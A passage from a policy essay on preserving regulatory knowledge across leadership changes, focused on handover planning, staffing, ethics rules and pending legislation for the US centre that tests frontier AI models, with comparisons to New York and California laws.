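| Fixed and staggered terms | Weakens; seats stay empty | Fails | Holds | Fails |
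| Overlap between leaders | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Advisory committees | Fails | Fails | Weakens | Fails |

Advisory committees are the least durable safeguard because a minister can easily dismiss them, although a good one may catch more mistakes than any archive. British commissions and regulators may also benefit more from fixed terms, since ministers there still need legal grounds to remove many chairs.

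The deputy, a handover overlap and, to a lesser extent, exit interviews preserve tacit knowledge. They all depend on people, and a hostile minister can move people quickly. A statute and a duty to publish last longer, but nobody can learn to read a test curve from them. A regulator therefore needs at least one safeguard of each kind, so that when a friendlier government arrives, the job still exists in law and experienced staff can help do it well again.

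Neglect is the easiest threat to deal with. Exit interviews and written reasons mostly fail because nobody is responsible for them, so an agency can prevent many of these failures by assigning each task to a named official and checking once a year that it was done. New legislation is the hardest threat to resist, and a regulator usually should not try. If a legislature debates a regulator's duties in public and votes to change them, the old policy should give way.

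With all of these safeguards in place, a government that inherited another MMS could still do most of what it needed to. It could dismiss a supervisor who took gifts, change drilling policy and ask the legislature to separate safety regulation from revenue collection, but it would find it much harder to hide what the inspectors had found.

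## How would a handover work at a body overseeing frontier AI developers?

Donald Trump cannot serve a third term, so a new president will take office on 20 January 2029, after the election on 7 November 2028. The Commerce Department and the US AI centre inside it will go through the usual handover. The transition laws suit an agency with hundreds of experts and cases that run for years, but the centre probably has a few dozen staff, and the models it tests can change a lot between an election and an inauguration.

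### Few experts, and richer employers

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules on appointment and pay. If each of the 15 had a 10.2% chance of leaving in a given year, the rate for senior executives at agencies whose mission does not suit the president, the chance of losing at least one within the year would be about 80%. A nuclear regulator that loses a corrosion expert probably has others, but in a group of 15, the person who leaves may be the only one who can judge whether a model's advice would really help somebody grow a dangerous virus.

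The bill caps these experts' pay at the vice president's salary. That is generous for a civil servant, but leading AI companies pay sought-after researchers far more, much of it in shares. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15, then withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Unlike any company, the centre can offer researchers the chance to study unreleased models from several rival developers. If a bad handover let its testing agreements lapse, the centre could lose recruits as well as access to those models.

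The power to hire quickly could help a new secretary replace a departed expert within weeks, but it also carries the risk that he could fill all 15 posts with qualified people who share his politics.

### Ties to the companies under test

Many people who know how to build a frontier model learned it at one of the companies that the centre tests. US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own financial interests, unless they obtain a waiver or an exemption applies. A former AI researcher may hold most of her savings in shares of a private company, which she cannot sell on a stock exchange. If she keeps them, she has to stay out of that company's tests. She may also have to stay out of tests that compare its models with a rival's, since a bad result for the rival could raise the value of her shares. A director with such holdings could supervise very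 little of the centre's work.

Federal ethics rules also normally bar new officials from working on matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. Another law restricts what officials may do after they leave, and bans them for life from representing a company before the government on specific matters they handled. But a tester may still join the company whose model he tested, as long as he withdrew from the work once he began discussing a job.

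A longer waiting period would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient tester with a job. But it would also discourage applicants who plan to spend two years in government and then return to industry, and the centre needs those people. It is better to require staff to disclose ties and sell shares than to require that they have no ties. Collin Burns's reported removal over his time at Anthropic suggests that a political test could exclude people the ethics rules would allow to serve.

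### Access, secrecy and tests that go out of date

The centre's testing agreements are voluntary. CAISI announced in May 2026 that they allow tests in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part. A new administration may want to renegotiate them, as this one did, and developers could use the renegotiation to offer less.

Some of the access also depends on personal trust. For example, a tester may know that one developer's test models arrive with a filter still switched on, and which engineer to call to have it removed the same afternoon. A successor who doesn't know about the filter could spend a week testing the model with it on and report that the model is safe.

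The companies may also have some influence over whether the centre survives. In June 2026 OpenAI and others talked to administration officials about the importance of preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They may support the centre because they find its tests useful. But an evaluator that needs a developer's support has a reason to avoid annoying that developer, particularly when new leaders are deciding whether to keep it.

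Secrecy makes all of this harder to pass on to a new leader. An incoming head of the EPA can read decades of published rules and court cases before the election, while an incoming head of the centre can read only a handful of reports unless the centre starts publishing again. If those reports omit the failed tests and the reasons for choosing a method, the new head can learn about them only from the staff.

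Testing methods can become obsolete even if nobody leaves. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied how to evaluate AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. He explained that older tests checked only whether the agent had made the right booking, so they could miss a huge mistake along the way. Testers now have to examine every step, so even a perfect archive of the older tests would preserve an outdated method.

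### How much could change in 74 days?

Researchers often measure AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that this time doubles about every 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

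If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(74/122), or about 1.5, in the 74 days between the 2028 election and the inauguration. If the centre then has no permanent head for six months, by the end of that period the length is about 4.3 times what it was at the election. The table starts from an invented figure of 100 hours and includes a slower rate for comparison.

| Date | Task length if it doubles every four months | If it doubles every eight months |
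|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2028 (election) | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 20 January 2029 (inauguration) | 150 hours | 120 hours |
| 20 April 2029 | 250 hours | 160 hours |
| 20 July 2029 | 430 hours | 210 hours |

This extrapolation is very uncertain because it assumes that a trend measured in 2026 will still hold more than two years later, and progress could slow down or speed up before then. Task length also doesn't measure danger directly, so a model that can work four times as long is not necessarily four times as good at hacking into a bank. But even at the slower rate, models would be able to handle tasks twice as long by July, and tests that were difficult on election day might be too easy by the summer.

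A new or acting commerce secretary could avoid the six-month vacancy by appointing a director on the first day, because the centre's director does not need Senate confirmation. H.R. 9363 would require the secretary to appoint a director within three months of the bill becoming law, but it sets no deadline for filling later vacancies.

### What should the review team hear?

Suppose the president-elect's agency review team arrives on 27 November 2028. The centre finished its briefing book by the legal deadline of 1 November. The book will be 80 days old by the inauguration, so the staff should date every statement about what models can do and update the book every two weeks.

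The most urgent page of the handover book is a calendar, which should list which developers expect to send models before the end of March, when each testing agreement expires, and who at the centre deals with each company. The team also needs to know which tests are no longer useful because every model passes, and which specialists have said they may leave. If two testers disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the book should give both views so that a new director can order another test before the model launches.

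The team's first written request should also ask what the centre has stopped doing and on whose instructions. Staff may hesitate to volunteer this while the outgoing leaders are still their bosses, and a direct question makes it easier for staff to answer.

### Who may hold company secrets?

Members of a review team are private citizens, and many will soon be looking for jobs. They can do their work with the calendar, the budget, the staffing plan and a general account of the testing methods. They don't need test results for an unreleased model, the instructions used to defeat its safeguards, or access to it. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so the centre's staff have good reason to refuse a casual request.

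A general account will not be enough if, for example, the centre has found that a model due for release on 25 January can attack power networks. The president-elect should hear about that before he takes office. The safest way is for a career official to brief one or two members of the transition team who have security clearances and no financial interest in any developer. The centre should normally get the developer's consent before including its secrets, and should record what it disclosed. But a company's right to secrecy should not keep a warning from the next president, so if the developer refuses, the official may have to describe the danger without the technical details.

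After the inauguration, the new appointees become officials and can see more, subject to the conflict rules. The centre should keep a list of who may see each company's material, and remove outgoing appointees from it the day they leave. They will still remember things that a rival would pay to know.

### Which tests should not stop?

The June 2026 executive order allows for up to 30 days of early government access to a model. Two such periods fit inside the 74-day handover. If the centre stopped work on election day and waited for new leaders, a developer could offer a model, wait the full 30 days and release it without any government test, then do the same with a second model.

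The centre should therefore keep testing models close to release, starting with tests for help with biological or chemical weapons and for serious cyberattacks. It should also continue work on any accident or attack that has already happened, because records of what an agent did may not last. Finally, it should keep repeating a few older tests in exactly the same way. These may be too easy to reveal much about the newest models, but a gap in the series would make it harder to tell later whether progress had sped up during the handover.

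The staff could postpone other work, such as a new guideline for companies, a large purchase of computing equipment or a year-long study, since the next director might reasonably want something different. The outgoing director could leave a written order naming the tests that continue and who may approve changes, so that staff would not have to guess.

### What may a new leader redirect?

A new director may move people from studying Chinese models to studying American ones, or the reverse. He may put cyberattacks ahead of biological weapons, replace a method he thinks is weak, or invite different companies to sign agreements. These changes are legitimate because voters chose the government that appointed him, and someone has to decide how to use a small staff.

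The director should not change a threshold for danger after seeing which model has crossed it. Suppose the centre's rule is to warn the White House if a model succeeds in more than 20% of simulated attacks, and a favoured company's model reaches 24%. Raising the limit to 30% that week would hide a finding. The director could legitimately raise it before the test because the simulation is unrealistic, if he published the reason and applied the new limit to everyone. It would help if the centre recorded and dated each threshold before a test begins.

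A new director who wants to drop an outdated testing method should first run the old and new tests side by side on at least one model. Otherwise nobody will know whether a better score on the new test came from a safer model or an easier test.

### What would a statute add?

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026, by 29 votes to none according to the committee's Republicans. It first adopted some amendments, according to the committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so the approved bill differs in places from the text Obernolte offered. If his text had applied during the centre's troubles of 2026, it would have left much to the leaders.

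| What happened in 2026 | Would the June text prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Two directors left within three months | No. The director has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal |
| Officials stopped the public reports | No. The director "may" publish evaluations but need not |
| A White House security memo left the centre out of its section on AI threats, according to Hindustan Times | Partly. The White House would have to include the director in its discussions of AI policy between agencies |
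| The budget stayed at $10 million | Partly. The text authorises $20 million a year, but Congress must still provide the money |
| The centre got a new name | Mostly. The law would fix the name |

The text also lets the director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Every year the secretary would have to tell Congress about the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages. Those reports would give the 2028 review team a record that the outgoing leaders could not easily withdraw. But the whole section would expire five years after becoming law. If Congress passed it in 2027, it would come up for renewal under the president elected in 2028.

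Funding is another weakness. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew that amendment too. The broader draft that he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June included $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A Senate bill from two Republicans and two Democrats would also establish standards and evaluation tools for AI, according to the U.S. Senate's *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026).

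The June draft would have made the centre more like a regulator. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, under the centre's oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On that schedule, an audit would fall due at each company between election day and July 2029 even if the centre had no director. The auditors would also be useful in a handover because they would remember the previous visit, although a company that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one.

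Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills approved by committees had reached the House floor by September. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

The FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and a court could review it. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

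These powers may clash with H.R. 9363, which forbids any government body to regulate a developer's related activity using information that the developer gave the centre. The ban should encourage companies to be candid. But if a voluntary test revealed an imminent danger, the company's lawyers could argue that the secretary may not rely on the result. Congress should write an exception for emergencies before it passes both bills, and tell developers about the exception before they hand over their models.

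The politics of these bills changed in November 2026, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Zoe Lofgren, the likely chair of the House Science Committee, plans to look into how the administration has treated scientific agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *These California lawmakers are positioned to reshape Washington's climate agenda* (2026). The committee oversees federal research and could demand to see the instruction that stopped the centre's reports. It can't pass a law alone, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain under divided government.

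### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The governor appoints the department's head, so a future governor could change the office's direction without amending the law. The department already supervises banks and insurers and knows how to handle confidential company records. To hire people who understand AI models, it will have to compete with the same companies that outbid the federal government.

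California's SB 53 requires big AI companies to publish safety frameworks and creates a way to report safety incidents (Jefferson Public Radio, *California regulated Big Tech, but just barely*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required safeguards and made developers potentially liable for harm. Reports under SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose director the governor appoints. A new governor could replace that director but not the attorney general, who enforces the law and is elected separately.

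California's next governor will be Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who defeated the Republican Steve Hilton, according to CBS News. He takes office on 4 January 2027, 62 days after the election. The campaign centred on living costs, housing, energy and relations with Washington, and gave little indication of how he will use the AI law. He has experience of both law enforcement and technical regulation, as a former state attorney general and as President Biden's health secretary, when he oversaw the FDA. Because the outgoing governor is also a Democrat, the handover will be a mild test of whether a regulator's knowledge and norms survive a change of leadership. Becerra's team should ask the emergency office how many incident reports it has received, who can interpret them and whether that person is staying.

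Two other Californian proposals would give private experts a larger role. An early version of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve independent bodies to certify AI developers. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, through which people could report an auditor's misconduct. Under either proposal, private organisations that do not change with the governor would hold much of the practical knowledge. The state would still need a few experts of its own to tell careful auditors from lenient ones.

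### One federal body or several state ones?

A single federal body can use secret intelligence, test models in classified settings and deal with foreign governments. It also puts scarce experts in one place. If 15 people are barely enough for Washington, five states that hire three each will have nobody to spare. Companies add that following many sets of rules is costly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the trade group CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

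State bodies are most useful in a federal handover because their leaders change at different times from federal ones. California and New York elect governors in 2026 and 2030, so neither is due for a new governor in January 2029. If the federal centre lost its director and its testing agreements that month, both states would still be collecting incident reports. A future federal director could use those reports to reconstruct what had happened in the meantime, but they would be a poor substitute for tests because companies file them only after something has gone wrong.

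This backup depends on how Congress treats state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on them for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, had complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

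A federal minimum with state reporting on top looks best for preserving knowledge. The federal government should do the testing, since duplicating it would divide the experts among too many agencies. The states can collect reports and enforce disclosure with far fewer specialists. With a common reporting form, companies could send the same report to every government entitled to it, which would remove much of the extra cost.

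### A commission or a single head?

*Slaughter* weakened the case for a commission, at least for one that makes rules or fines developers. A commission can still help when the new president is not hostile to it, because five members remember more than one director and a member who disagrees can publish a dissent. But if the president dismisses three of them, the other two may lack a quorum. An emergency order against a dangerous model could then be delayed until the Senate confirms a replacement, while developers keep improving their models.

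A single head can decide the same day, and the government can normally appoint an acting replacement. But one dismissal changes the whole leadership. A career deputy and a chief scientist who both know the developers would reduce that risk, as long as the new head doesn't remove them too.

A single official is the better choice for emergency orders, since speed matters and a court can review the decision afterwards. Testing needs people who will report the same result to any president, so the testers would fit better in a purely investigative body. Even after *Slaughter*, Congress may be able to protect the head of such a body from removal. Developers could still refuse the tests unless Congress required them.
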